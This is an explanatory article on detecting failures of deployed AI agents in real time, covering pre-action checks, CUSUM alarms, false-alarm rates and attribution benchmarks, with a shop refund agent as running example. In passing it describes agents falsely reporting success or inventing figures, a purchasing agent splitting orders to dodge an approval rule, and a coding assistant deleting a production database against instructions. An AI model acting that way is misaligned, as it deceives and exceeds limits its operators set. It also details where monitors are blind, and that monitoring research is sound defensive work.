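# Detecting Failures of Deployed AI Agents in Real Time

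## What real-time failure detection is

Real-time failure detection means checking an AI agent's behaviour while the agent is still working, so that software or a person can stop a mistake or limit its harm. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that read from or act on other software such as a database, a payment service or a mailbox. An agent with a payment tool may send money by mistake before anyone reads its output, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

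### How an agent works

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer service, and a customer writes that the kettle she ordered arrived broken and asks for her money back. The shop has given the agent standing instructions to refund damaged goods once, at the price paid, and to confirm by email. The agent has three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund, and send an email. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates data tools, which retrieve information, from action tools, which change something. The order lookup is a data tool, and the other two are action tools.

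The agent works in a loop. The language model receives the instructions and the customer's message and forms a plan. It then writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a request to look up order 4417. The model can only write text, so ordinary software around it carries out the call and passes back the result, say one kettle, $40, delivered on Tuesday. The model then writes the next call, a refund of $40 on order 4417, reads the confirmation, writes the email and finishes. A check can run after the model writes each call and before the software carries it out.

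A run is one attempt at one task, from instruction to finish. Its trace is the record of that attempt, which includes the model's outputs, the tool calls, their results and, if the shop keeps it, the model's reasoning text. A failure is any departure from what the user, the operator (here the shop) or the law required of the agent, whether or not harm follows. If the agent refunds the $40 but never sends the email, it has failed, even though the consequences are minor. An incident is a failure that causes harm or comes close to it. Refunding $400 instead of $40 is an incident if the money leaves the shop's account, or if a clerk happens to cancel the payment in time.

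Silent failures raise no error, and the agent may even report them as successes. Suppose the customer has two orders and the agent refunds the wrong one. The payment service receives a valid order number and a plausible amount, so it returns a confirmation, and the agent tells the customer that the refund succeeded.

Or the agent may email the customer that her refund is on its way without having called the refund tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a lightweight monitor (an automated check that reads a run as it unfolds) with a rule against invented results, which withholds an answer if it contains a number found in no tool result. The rule cannot detect the fabrication when the agent has called no tool at all, because there is nothing to compare the answer with. In the shop's case, it would probably miss the false email even if the agent had called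 a tool, because the $40 in the email also appears in the order lookup.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) lists further ways agents go wrong partway through a run: they loop, make repeated tool errors, drift from the goal, or absorb corrupted content without visible signs. A string of tool errors is easy to find in a trace, but drift may look like ordinary work.

### The definition, and what it leaves out

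The fullest statement of the idea comes from a non-profit, in Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which appeared in Partnership on AI's resource library in September 2025. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and then either halts the run or hands the matter to a person. All of these parts count. A dashboard that turns red in an empty room has flagged an anomaly, but it hasn't stopped anything or reached anyone. The report's reason for watching the run itself is that design and setting shape how an agent fails, while the agent's actions directly cause the incident. (How much detection an agent needs depends, on its account, on stakes, reversibility and what the agent's design lets it do.)

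How close detection comes to real time is usually measured by detection delay, the time or number of steps between the start of a failure and the first alert. For the refund, the alert needs to come before the payment goes out. An alert ten seconds after the payment may still arrive during the run and stop a misleading email, but the shop now has to get its money back.

Testing before release is something else. The shop might run its agent on 500 invented complaints and find that it picks the wrong order in five of them. That helps the shop decide whether to launch. It can't tell anyone which of today's customers is getting the wrong refund. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to products from major companies that failed in use although they had gone through safety testing. (Srikumar leads the AI safety programme at Partnership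 on AI, so the two sources are not independent.)

Logging means storing the trace. A monitor needs much of the same data, but storing a trace doesn't alert anyone. Review after the run goes further by checking the stored trace, and it can be just as automated as live monitoring. *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an open-source software body, describes software that checks completed traces for duration, cost, loops and tool errors, and passes unusual ones to people. Live alerts use a separate set of exported figures, such as each tool's failure rate. A nightly review might well find the wrong-order refund, and the shop could correct the agent's instructions by morning, but the review would not have stopped the payment. After an unsanctioned incident in its own cyber testing, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body,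 similarly said that active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner, as Dunton reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

Permission limits work without detecting anything. If the shop caps the refund tool at $50, the agent cannot issue the $400 refund, whether or not anyone is monitoring it. *guardscope* (2026) classifies the controls that act on running agents, and it puts access control, behaviour monitoring, checks on tool traffic and content screening in separate classes.

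Monitoring is useful even when an agent has tight limits. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that this is because limits assume you can predict the failures, and monitoring is for those you can't. But monitoring seems useful for predictable failures too. A refund on the wrong order is a predictable mistake, and the $50 cap still lets it through, because the cap applies to refunds in general, while whether this refund is right depends on what the customer wrote and bought. The cap still applies when the monitor misses something, which is a good reason to have both.

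### Before an action, during it, and across many steps

Partnership on AI recommends checks at three points in an agent's work, on the ground that no single control catches every problem.

A check before an action examines a tool call that the model has proposed but the software has not yet carried out. In the refund run, it can compare the proposed $400 with the $40 on the order and refuse the call. *Soteria* (2026), a system that holds agents to formally stated rules, uses this kind of check. Its monitor keeps a list of completed tool calls. When the agent proposes another, the monitor provisionally adds it to the list, with the result left blank, and tests the extended list against its safety rules. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and returns a reason. Because the monitor tests the whole list, it can also enforce rules that depend on earlier calls, such as "no second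 refund on the same order."

Such a check can't take the action's result into account. For example, the agent might request a $40 refund and the payment service might mistakenly confirm $400. *Soteria* therefore checks again after the tool responds, using the rules that depend on the response. The refund has already been made by then, but the monitor can still hold back the email and call a clerk. This second check comes just after the action. A check during an action makes most sense when the action is long. If the agent has no refund tool and uses a browser tool on the shop's website instead, a single refund takes a series of clicks and keystrokes, and a monitor could stop the agent after it opens the wrong order and before it presses "confirm".

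Other failures are visible only across multiple steps. For example, a call to refund $40 might time out even though the payment went through. The agent tries again, and the customer gets $80, but each call looks fine on its own. Similarly, if an agent looks up the same order forty times, each lookup looks fine by itself.

Real-time failure detection also covers omissions, but these are hard to detect before the task ends. *Soteria* distinguishes safety rules, which state what must never happen, from liveness rules, which state what must happen eventually, and it checks the liveness rules when the task is complete. Until then, an agent that hasn't sent a required email may still send it. The shop could get an earlier alert by adding a deadline, such as requiring the email within two minutes of the refund.

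None of these rules catches the $40 refund on the wrong order. To catch it, a person or another language model has to compare the customer's complaint with the contents of both orders and judge which one she meant.

### Blocking checks and parallel checks

A blocking check must finish before the agent takes its next action, while a parallel check runs as the agent continues. Suppose a check takes two seconds and a refund takes half a second. A blocking check would delay the customer's refund by two seconds. Running the same check in parallel would add no delay, but any alert would arrive a second and a half after the money was sent.

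OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with its tools, describes both modes for checking an incoming request. It advises blocking when starting the main agent would cost or risk too much, and running in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding work the system may have to discard. The shop can discard a lookup but not a refund, so it could reasonably let lookups proceed under a parallel check and put blocking checks on the refund and the email.

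A blocking check can be fast. The rule-based monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* took a median of 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds of language-model time. The wait becomes noticeable when the check calls a language model, and longer still when it needs a person's decision. OpenAI's documentation gives an example in which an agent tries to cancel a customer's order. The software records a request for approval instead of carrying out the call, and saves the state of the run. Once a person approves or rejects the request, the same run resumes from where it stopped, even if hours have passed.

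Where the developer attaches the check matters as much as the mode. In OpenAI's system, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the shop's front-desk agent passes the case to a specialist refund agent, the input check has already run, and the output check won't run until after the refund is paid. In its documentation, OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

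### How many agent tools change things

Real-time failure detection is urgent now because people increasingly install agent tools that can change things, not just read them. In a large sample of public agent tools, these action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A mistake with such a tool can cause damage during the run, before anyone reviews it.

Srikumar and Nguyen describe those percentages as the share of action tools that agents "use", which differs slightly from the original study. That study, Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), examined 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model classified each tool as perception (it reads data), reasoning (it analyses) or action (it modifies something outside the agent), and human validators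 agreed with its label 81% of the time.

The study's "usage" figures are based on downloads, and download records existed for only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. Each installation of a server counted as one use of every tool on it, and nobody observed whether an agent then called any of them. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out, not what companies run every day. Action tools make up 36% of published tools when the tools are not weighted by downloads. For the start of the series, AISI's own summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives 24%, while the paper gives 27%. The end point is the same in both, and the rise was steeper among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%, so the upward trend looks reliable even if the exact percentages do not.

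Counts of actual tool calls are less alarming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on a sample of 998,481 calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, and 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The sample covers only one company's traffic, and Anthropic's own model made these classifications, often without access to what the customer's system did next. Still, the two studies are compatible, because an action such as editing a file can usually be undone.

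A low average is also a poor guide to any particular agent. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Partnership on AI counts both financial transactions and sent messages as irreversible. By that definition, two of the three calls in the shop's refund run cannot be undone. Tools for moving money are also becoming more common. Stein found 47 public servers able to execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

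## Why failures are hard to catch while they happen

Detecting a failure helps only if there is still time to act on the alert. The condition is:

$$\text{detection delay} + \text{response time} < \text{time until the harm is permanent}$$

Response time runs from the first alert to the intervention that stops or reverses the action. Detection delay and the right-hand side are both measured from the start of the failure.

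### The deadline in the refund example

Suppose the shop's agent is about to refund the wrong order. The failure starts when the model writes the refund call. The payment service pays within half a second, then lets the shop cancel the payment for ten minutes. A parallel check that takes two seconds leaves almost all of that time for a response. If the alert triggers an automatic cancellation, the shop gets its money back. If the alert goes to a clerk who opens it fifteen minutes later, the shop can no longer cancel the payment. A faster monitor would not have helped, because halving the check time saves only one second out of fifteen minutes.

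Nobody can recall the email once the mail server accepts it. The harm is permanent in under a second, so any check has to finish before the agent sends it. The two-second parallel check that is fast enough for the refund would be too late here.

In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) uses similar reasoning to decide which of an organisation's rules to enforce during a run. Koch recommends runtime enforcement when mistakes are hard to undo and when software can observe the relevant facts before the action. A later review may be enough if staff can still audit and correct the action.

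The deadline can also be very short in steps. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* applied its monitors to a public collection of recorded agent runs, 771 of which had failed. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the start of the failure, and only 6.9% had nine or more steps left. A monitor that needs ten steps of evidence would therefore have been too late for nearly all of these failures. The end of a run is only an approximate deadline, because a payment can become permanent in the middle of a run and staff can sometimes reverse a result afterwards.

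### Rare failures and many false alarms

Response time depends on how many alerts people have to read, and most alerts can be false even when the monitor is quite accurate. For example, if an agent service handles 100,000 runs a day, 0.1% of them fail, and its monitor flags 95% of the failing runs and 1% of the healthy ones, the monitor will raise 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones each day. The assumed figures are illustrative but not pessimistic.

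The monitor correctly flags 95 of the 100 failing runs and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 healthy ones, so its precision is 95 out of 1,094, or 8.7%. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alert, reviewing the day's alerts takes 91 hours, which would require twelve people working eight-hour shifts without breaks.

False alerts become more common if the monitor checks every step, as it usually must to raise an alert before the run ends. If each run has 50 steps and each check has a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, the chance that a healthy run passes all 50 checks without an alert is 0.999 to the power of 50, or about 95.1%. The other 4.9% of healthy runs produce about 4,900 false alerts a day.

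| Monitor | Healthy runs flagged per day | Failing runs flagged per day | Precision | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check per run, 1% false alarms | 999 | 95 | 8.7% | 91 hours |
| 50 checks per run, 0.1% false alarms each | about 4,900 | 95 | 1.9% | about 414 hours |
| One check per run, 0.1% false alarms | 100 | 95 | 49% | 16 hours |

The middle row assumes that false alarms at different steps are independent. If the same oddity in a run sets off several checks, fewer healthy runs trigger a false alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) describes the same problem in text as a language model generates it. A typical response in that study has about 120 tokens, or word fragments, and the detector could misfire on any of them. To keep false alarms to 1% of clean responses, it must misfire on no more than about one token in 10,000.

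*E-valuator* (2025) keeps false alarms from accumulating over the steps by treating monitoring as a statistical test that continues through the run. After each step, it divides the probability of seeing the scores so far in a failing run by the probability of seeing them in a successful one, and it raises an alert when this ratio passes a threshold. With a threshold of 100, a successful run has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering an alert, however many steps it has. The exact guarantee requires knowing both probabilities. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a less conservative version that sets the threshold from a sample of past runs, with a guarantee that holds for most such samples but not all. *Learn then Bet* (2026) uses a related approach to train the monitor, with an error budget that sets how many false interventions to accept in order to detect more failures.

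These methods can move the service from the middle row of the table back to the top row, but they don't change the top row's precision, which is limited by how rare failures are. For about half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the failure rate, here 0.1%. A monitor that is good at scoring failing runs above healthy ones can still miss that target. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work on agents had already found that monitors could rank well without giving usable first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

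The argument is weaker for agents that fail often. If 5% of runs fail, the original monitor's precision rises to 83%, but the monitor produces 5,700 alerts a day. Reading them takes 475 hours, so the shop would do better to fix the agent than to hire reviewers.

Failures also differ in severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores how bad an agent's violations are separately from how often they happen, because an average can hide rare catastrophes. A shop could likewise send a person only the alerts about large refunds and leave the rest to software. This would save hours of review without requiring a better monitor, though some small failures would get through.

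### Speed against false alarms

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but waiting leaves less time before the deadline. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the early days of factory quality control. Their standard rule is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which Page proposed in 1954.

Let x be whatever the monitor records at a step, such as whether a tool call returned an error. Let f₀(x) be the probability of that record in a healthy run, and f₁(x) its probability in a failing run. The monitor keeps a score S, which starts at zero, and updates it at each step t:

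$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right)$$

The detector raises an alarm when its score, S, reaches a threshold *h*. Each record raises the score if it is more typical of failing runs and lowers it if it is more typical of healthy ones. The score can't go below zero, so a later failure doesn't first have to offset a negative score left by a long healthy stretch.

Suppose 10% of tool calls return an error in healthy runs and 50% do in failing ones. With natural logarithms, each error adds log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 to the score and each success subtracts 0.59. In a healthy run the score drifts down and stays near zero. Once a failure starts, half the calls return errors and the score rises by about 0.5 a step on average. This average rise is *D*, the information per step that separates failing from healthy behaviour. (Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

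The threshold *h* controls both kinds of error. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, reports that the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^*h* steps and that, when the threshold is high, the mean detection delay is about *h*/*D* steps. For one false alarm per 10,000 steps, *h* is the natural logarithm of 10,000, about 9.2. With *D* = 0.5, the delay is about 18 steps. Even if every call returned an error from the moment the failure began, the score would need six steps to reach the threshold.

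The refund run has three tool calls, so it would end long before the alarm. In a 50-step run, the alarm would on average come too late for any failure that starts in the last 18 steps.

Reducing false alarms further adds little delay. The service with 100,000 runs a day and 50 steps a run takes five million steps a day, so one false alarm per 10,000 steps means up to 500 a day. Cutting that to 50 a day raises *h* to 11.5 and the delay from 18 steps to 23. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives formulas in which the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. A weak signal adds much more delay. If *D* falls from 0.5 to 0.05 at the original threshold, the delay goes from 18 steps to 184.

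*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which simulated data change at observation 500, but too slightly to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but would also have produced a false alarm at observation 112.

A better alarm rule wouldn't shorten the delay much. Lorden proved in 1971 that, as the limit on false alarms becomes strict, no rule has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, and Moustakides showed in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. A popular adjustment is to ignore isolated flags and wait for several in a row. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tried this on language-model responses, lowering the threshold each time to keep the false-alarm rate fixed. The detectors flagged more tokens before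 failures, but the first alarm came no earlier because the detector had to wait for the required number of flags. To shorten the delay much, a developer has to record data that better distinguishes failing runs from successful ones.

### Where agents break the assumptions

The basic version of these results makes three assumptions that don't hold for agents: steps are independent, the developer knows both f₀ and f₁, and the failure continues until the alarm.

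An agent's steps depend on one another. An agent that gets an error usually tries again, so a brief outage at the payment service can produce four errors in a row in a healthy run. The basic rule counts them as four separate pieces of evidence. A known repair is to calculate the probability of each step given everything that came before it. Xie and colleagues give a version of CUSUM that does this, and under some conditions its delay follows the same kind of formula. But the developer then needs a model of how a healthy agent behaves after every possible history. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this harder version of the problem is more relevant to language models, and adds that behaviour may keep shifting after the change. A developer also can't just add a safety margin for dependence. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum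 Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) found that, even in a simple model where each value depends on the previous one, the effect of dependence on the information per step can be counterintuitive.

The distributions are a bigger problem. A healthy agent may complete the same task in different ways on different days, which Rabanser and colleagues measure by repeating tasks and comparing the actions, so f₀ has to cover a lot of variation. Estimating f₁ requires examples of failures that may not have happened yet. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* avoids needing f₁ by training a monitor on healthy runs only. The monitor predicts the agent's next step and feeds the size of its prediction errors into a CUSUM score. But it learns only what is healthy for that particular agent. Without recalibration, it flagged 75% of healthy runs when applied to a different language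 model doing the same tasks. Recalibrating on the new model largely restored its ability to tell failing runs from healthy ones, so a team that changes its agent's underlying model should expect to recalibrate the monitor too.

Itkin's study of invented text shows how much assuming the wrong distribution can delay detection. At a false-alarm rate of one per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM rule that assumed bell-shaped distributions took 41 tokens. A neural network that learned its own score caught fewer than a third of the cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Itkin calculates that the learned score used less than a quarter of the information in the data, and that recalibration couldn't recover the rest. The study used text rather than tool calls, so these delays won't apply to agents, but the reason they exceeded the minimum probably does.

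Finally, the formulas assume the monitor can keep collecting evidence until it has enough, but an agent's run may end first. Most of the failed runs in that public collection would have ended too soon. The 18 steps in the example are best read as what an ideal monitor could achieve with a moderately strong signal and a long run.

### Steps that are harmless one at a time

Some failures leave little evidence in any individual step. Koch describes a purchasing agent whose organisation requires human approval for any purchase above €5,000. If a user asks for €9,000 worth of laptops, the agent might place two orders of €4,500 each. Each order is under the limit, from an approved supplier, and for something the user wanted, but together they get around the approval rule, whether or not anything in the model's reasoning aimed at that.

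The failure starts with the second order. Any earlier alert would be a false alarm, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Once the software places the second order, the organisation has committed the money. The only time to prevent the failure is after the model writes the call for the second order and before the software carries it out.

A rule about past steps can use that gap. The shop's "no second refund on the same order" was one such rule, and a limit on total spending per day would stop the laptops. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, covers software that turns each message in a conversation into true-or-false statements and checks them against rules about what has happened so far. *SoK* describes this kind of checking as the most immediately deployable material it covers. It also notes that simple true-or-false logic can't express a rate over a period, because it can't do arithmetic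 on past events. For the same reason, a limit on total spending needs a rule language that can add.

The harder part is thinking of a rule that separates failures from normal work. An agent with 20 tools has 400 possible ordered pairs of tool calls and 8,000 possible sequences of three, and nearly all of them are fine. Reading a customer's file and then posting to a staff channel is routine, unless the post contains the customer's address. A rule against that sequence would block a lot of legitimate work. A rule against posting addresses would need to recognise an address even when the agent has paraphrased it as "the blue house opposite the station". A language model reading the whole trace might well recognise it, but it would also take time to run and could raise false alarms.

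Gradual drift is also hard to catch as it happens, because each step follows sensibly from the last. After thirty steps, the agent may be working on something nobody asked for. A score that accumulates across steps, such as CUSUM, suits drift better than a check on single steps because many small deviations can add up to an alarm. However, it can't raise that alarm until enough steps have passed for the deviations to add up.

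### Failures that raise no error

A monitor may gather no evidence of a silent failure, such as the $40 refund on the wrong order. If it records only the form and result of the refund call, which look the same as in a healthy run, then f₁ and f₀ are identical. The logarithm of their ratio is therefore zero, so *D* is zero and the expected delay *h*/*D* is infinite. Lowering the threshold would only cause more false alarms.

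*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes a real run in which an agent invented a figure. The CUSUM score stayed flat because the invention didn't affect anything the monitor measured. A different check caught it by looking for the figure in the tool results. Comparing the answer with the tool results doesn't help if a tool result itself contains a wrong but plausible value. Someone then has to supply an outside reference, such as a second database.

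Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, propose checking for unusual inputs as a first layer of monitoring. Because the agent may handle an unusual input well, they add a second layer that shows a human operator the system's internal workings. They also note that no detector can learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs where the two overlap. In the refund case, a customer with two recent orders is an entirely familiar input, and in live use no label identifies the right order.

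Comparing the refund with the customer's complaint would make *D* larger. If she complained about a kettle and the refunded order was for a toaster, the mismatch is strong evidence of a failure after a single step. But the comparison takes time, whether a language model or a person makes it.

### What a blocking check costs

A blocking check holds an action until it is approved. The action can't do harm while it waits, so even a response that takes an hour can still prevent the harm. However, the check also delays people whose runs are healthy.

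If a model needs three seconds per step, a 50-step run takes two and a half minutes. If another language model checks every step before it goes ahead, at two seconds per check, the run takes over four minutes. If only five of the steps can change anything and the developer makes the run wait for checks only on those, the checks add ten seconds.

Human approval is slower and much more expensive. If all 100,000 daily runs include a refund and a person spends five minutes approving each one, the shop needs over 8,300 hours of work a day, or more than a thousand full-time reviewers. If it requires approval only for refunds above $200, and those are 2% of the total, it needs about 21 reviewers. The other 98% then go out without a person's approval, including the refund on the wrong order.

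False alarms also add waiting time. If a blocking monitor wrongly stops 1% of healthy runs and the queue for a reviewer is half an hour, the average delay is 18 seconds per healthy run. But the whole delay falls on the wrongly stopped runs, so 999 customers a day wait half an hour for no reason. Koch warns that people will bypass controls that make a system too hard to use. The wait can also cause a failure, for example if the agent has reserved the last replacement kettle and the reservation expires before a reviewer approves the run.

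### Failures that a simple rule can stop

Most of these difficulties concern monitors that infer a failure from patterns in a run. They apply much less to rules about a single action, and many serious failures consist of a single action. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A rule enforced outside the model that required approval for any deletion in production would probably have stopped it.

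The theory supports this reply. If an action never occurs in healthy runs, f₀ is zero for that action, and a single occurrence sends the CUSUM score past any threshold. Speed and false alarms don't trade off here, because the first occurrence is conclusive. Xie and colleagues also describe a simpler rule, the Shewhart chart, which considers only the latest observation. It has the best chance of catching a change the moment it occurs, for a given limit on false alarms. The shop needs this immediate detection when the first bad action is the one that does the damage.

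The base-rate problem shrinks as well, since a rule that almost never fires on healthy runs produces few false alerts even at 100,000 runs a day. The evidence is promising but limited. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a check that recomputed each run's total from its tool results caught 60% of failures, and 96% when combined with a check that the agent had made every required call. It flagged none of 63 healthy runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4.6%, which would mean over 4,600 false alerts a day. Another check, on whether each tool result had a form that the tool could return, flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, which lowers the upper limit to about 160 a day. The detection rates also come from tasks with a total to recompute, which a lot of office work lacks.

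Even simple rules have exceptions, so someone has to keep them up to date. For example, "never refund more than the price on the order" is a sensible rule until the shop decides to pay for return postage. After that, a $45 refund on a $40 kettle is correct if the customer paid $5 to send it back.

Still, the reply is largely right. A rule can stop a refund above the order price, a second refund, a payment to an unapproved supplier or the deletion of protected data, provided the software can read the relevant facts before the action. A completion check can catch a missing email. The hard cases are a subset:

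- Actions that are valid in form but wrong for this user, such as the refund on the wrong order.
- Permitted steps that add up to a failure in a combination nobody wrote a rule for.
- Gradual drift away from the task, especially in short runs.
- False but plausible information, when the monitor has no independent source to compare it with.

The size of this subset depends heavily on the agent. Koch notes that an approved-supplier rule is far easier to enforce when the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials. The shop's agent has three narrow tools, so a few rules cover most of what it can do wrong. An assistant that clicks through websites leaves many more hard cases, because a rule about a click is difficult to write without knowing what the button does.

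## How well detectors do in controlled tests

Most published evidence on failure detectors comes from recorded runs. Researchers collect traces whose outcomes they know, hide the outcomes from a detector, and count how often it identifies them correctly. This lets them compare many detectors on the same failures, which would be hard in a live service. But the scores depend on the task the researchers give the detector, and most experiments use runs that have already ended.

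### Three different tasks

Suppose the shop's agent looks up an order, refunds the wrong one and sends an email. A researcher could use the trace for three different tests:

- Finished-run detection: the detector reads all three steps and decides whether the run failed.
- Attribution: the detector is told that the run failed and names the step or agent at fault, here the refund.
- Early alarm: the detector reads one step at a time and decides after each whether to raise an alarm.

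Only the early alarm is real-time detection. Attribution helps a developer debug a failure that someone has already noticed. Finished-run detection, like the nightly review described earlier, comes too late to stop the payment. A detector that scores well on either of these tasks may still give poor early alarms, because with the whole trace it can use evidence that doesn't exist yet when the payment is about to go out, such as the final email or the total number of steps in the run.

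Papers often merge these tasks. For example, the survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) uses "failure diagnosis" to cover whether a run failed, why, and when the failure became inevitable. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks apart by scoring detectors on the information available before, during and after a run. The paper compares its benchmark with twelve earlier ones, none of which scores a detector on unfinished runs.

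### Four families of detector

Fixed rules, like those in *Soteria*, test a proposed tool call together with the earlier calls and their results. Developers usually write the rules, but a language model can too. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a debugging system of the same name that generates rules from the tools' specifications, the operator's policy and the run so far. Each rule has a guard, which determines when the rule applies, and an assertion, which must be true when it does. In one run, an agent looks up a product and reports 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx writes a rule that counts the options in the tool's response and compares the total with the agent's. Fixed rules typically miss actions that are valid but mistaken, such as the refund of the wrong order.

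Anomaly detectors score how far a run's sequence of steps departs from those of healthy runs. A simple one records which tool normally follows which, then measures the share of unfamiliar transitions in a new run. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a neural network that compresses the sequence into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct the steps from them. It reconstructs sequences poorly when they differ from its training examples. It also compares the compressed sequence with the task, to catch plans that are sensible but don't fit it. Anomaly detectors tend to miss failures whose steps look normal, such as a run that stops too early.

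The third family of detectors looks for uncertainty or unfamiliarity. One uncertainty signal is the spread of probabilities over the model's next word, which doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong. For unfamiliar inputs, Flehmig and colleagues distinguish those that look new but need the same response from those where the right response has changed. A kettle complaint written in an unusual dialect is the first kind, and flagging it would usually be a false alarm.

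A detector can also look for unfamiliarity inside the model. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes, just before each step. They calculate:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert\frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert$$

Here *h*ₜ is the list of *d* activations at step *t*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation across successful runs. The score *z*ₜ measures how unusual the step is, and the run's score is its highest *z*ₜ. The method needs no examples of failure, but it needs a new set of successful runs for each agent and type of task. It also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a closed model usually lack.

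Detectors in the last family use a second language model to judge the run. The model reads the trace as text, often with the task or a checklist, and returns a verdict or a score. This is the most flexible of the four families and the only one with a plausible chance of catching the wrong-order refund. Its typical weakness is that the judge relies on the agent's own account of what happened.

### Naming the step at fault

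Attribution, which means identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, has the most datasets. The usual starting point is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems, 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-built ones, and people labelled the responsible agent and step. The original methods all used language-model judges, and the best named the right step in about 25% of the runs from automatically generated systems and 9% of those from hand-built ones. Judges that read the history one step at a time were better at finding the step, while judges that read it all at once were better at finding the agent.

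Later methods have done better. Naagarajan and Streif list published results of up to 52% on the generated systems and 29% on the hand-built ones. They also calculate the accuracy of rules that ignore the trace. Always naming the first step is right 16% of the time on the generated systems, and always naming the last is right 12% of the time on the hand-built ones. The original 9% was therefore lower than such a rule would score. Six of the ten published results they re-examined clearly beat the best such rule, so some of the progress is real.

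Always naming the last step works far better on the researchers' own dataset, SILENT-Bench. On the groups of runs where agents mostly fail by giving up, it is right 67% to 96% of the time, and no method they tested there matches it. This is largely because of how the researchers label failures. When an agent gives up while the task is still achievable, no action caused the failure, so they label the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

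Researchers replayed runs on a fresh copy of the database to look for a turning point, meaning the first action after which the correct result was out of reach. Only 66 of 596 failed runs had a confirmed turning point. On those runs, the performance of rules that don't use the run's content fell to near chance.

Other runs have too many candidate errors. TRAIL is a 2025 benchmark of 148 human-annotated traces. Of the 143 that Naagarajan and Streif analysed, 81% had more than one marked error, and the average was about four per trace.

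When a run contains several errors, AgentRx looks for the critical failure, the first error from which the agent doesn't recover. This can differ from the error labelled in the dataset. In one Who&When run, the labelled error came from a web-browsing agent, but the system recovered by switching to a file-reading agent. The system failed later, when it invented a file path.

The AgentRx dataset now contains 170 failed runs, drawn from simulated shop service, diagnosis of real cloud incidents, web tasks and two earlier collections including Who&When. People took 20 to 24 minutes to label each run. Three annotators independently labelled 30 runs, and their average agreement was 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. AgentRx checks its generated rules at every step and gives any violations to a language-model judge, which picks the critical step and one of nine causes.

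Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that, on an earlier version of the dataset with 115 runs, the method improved accuracy over prompted judges by 23.6 percentage points for locating the failure and 22.9 points for identifying its root cause. On the larger version, Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over prior work in locating the failure step, and 30% over their own judge baselines in naming the cause. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, since a rise from 20% to 35% is a gain of 15 percentage points but also an improvement of 75%.

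AgentRx would be easier to adapt to live use than most attribution systems, because it builds and checks each rule using only the steps so far. The experiment doesn't test live use, though, because the judge receives the whole trace and knows the run failed. The dataset also contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often the generated rules would fire on successful ones.

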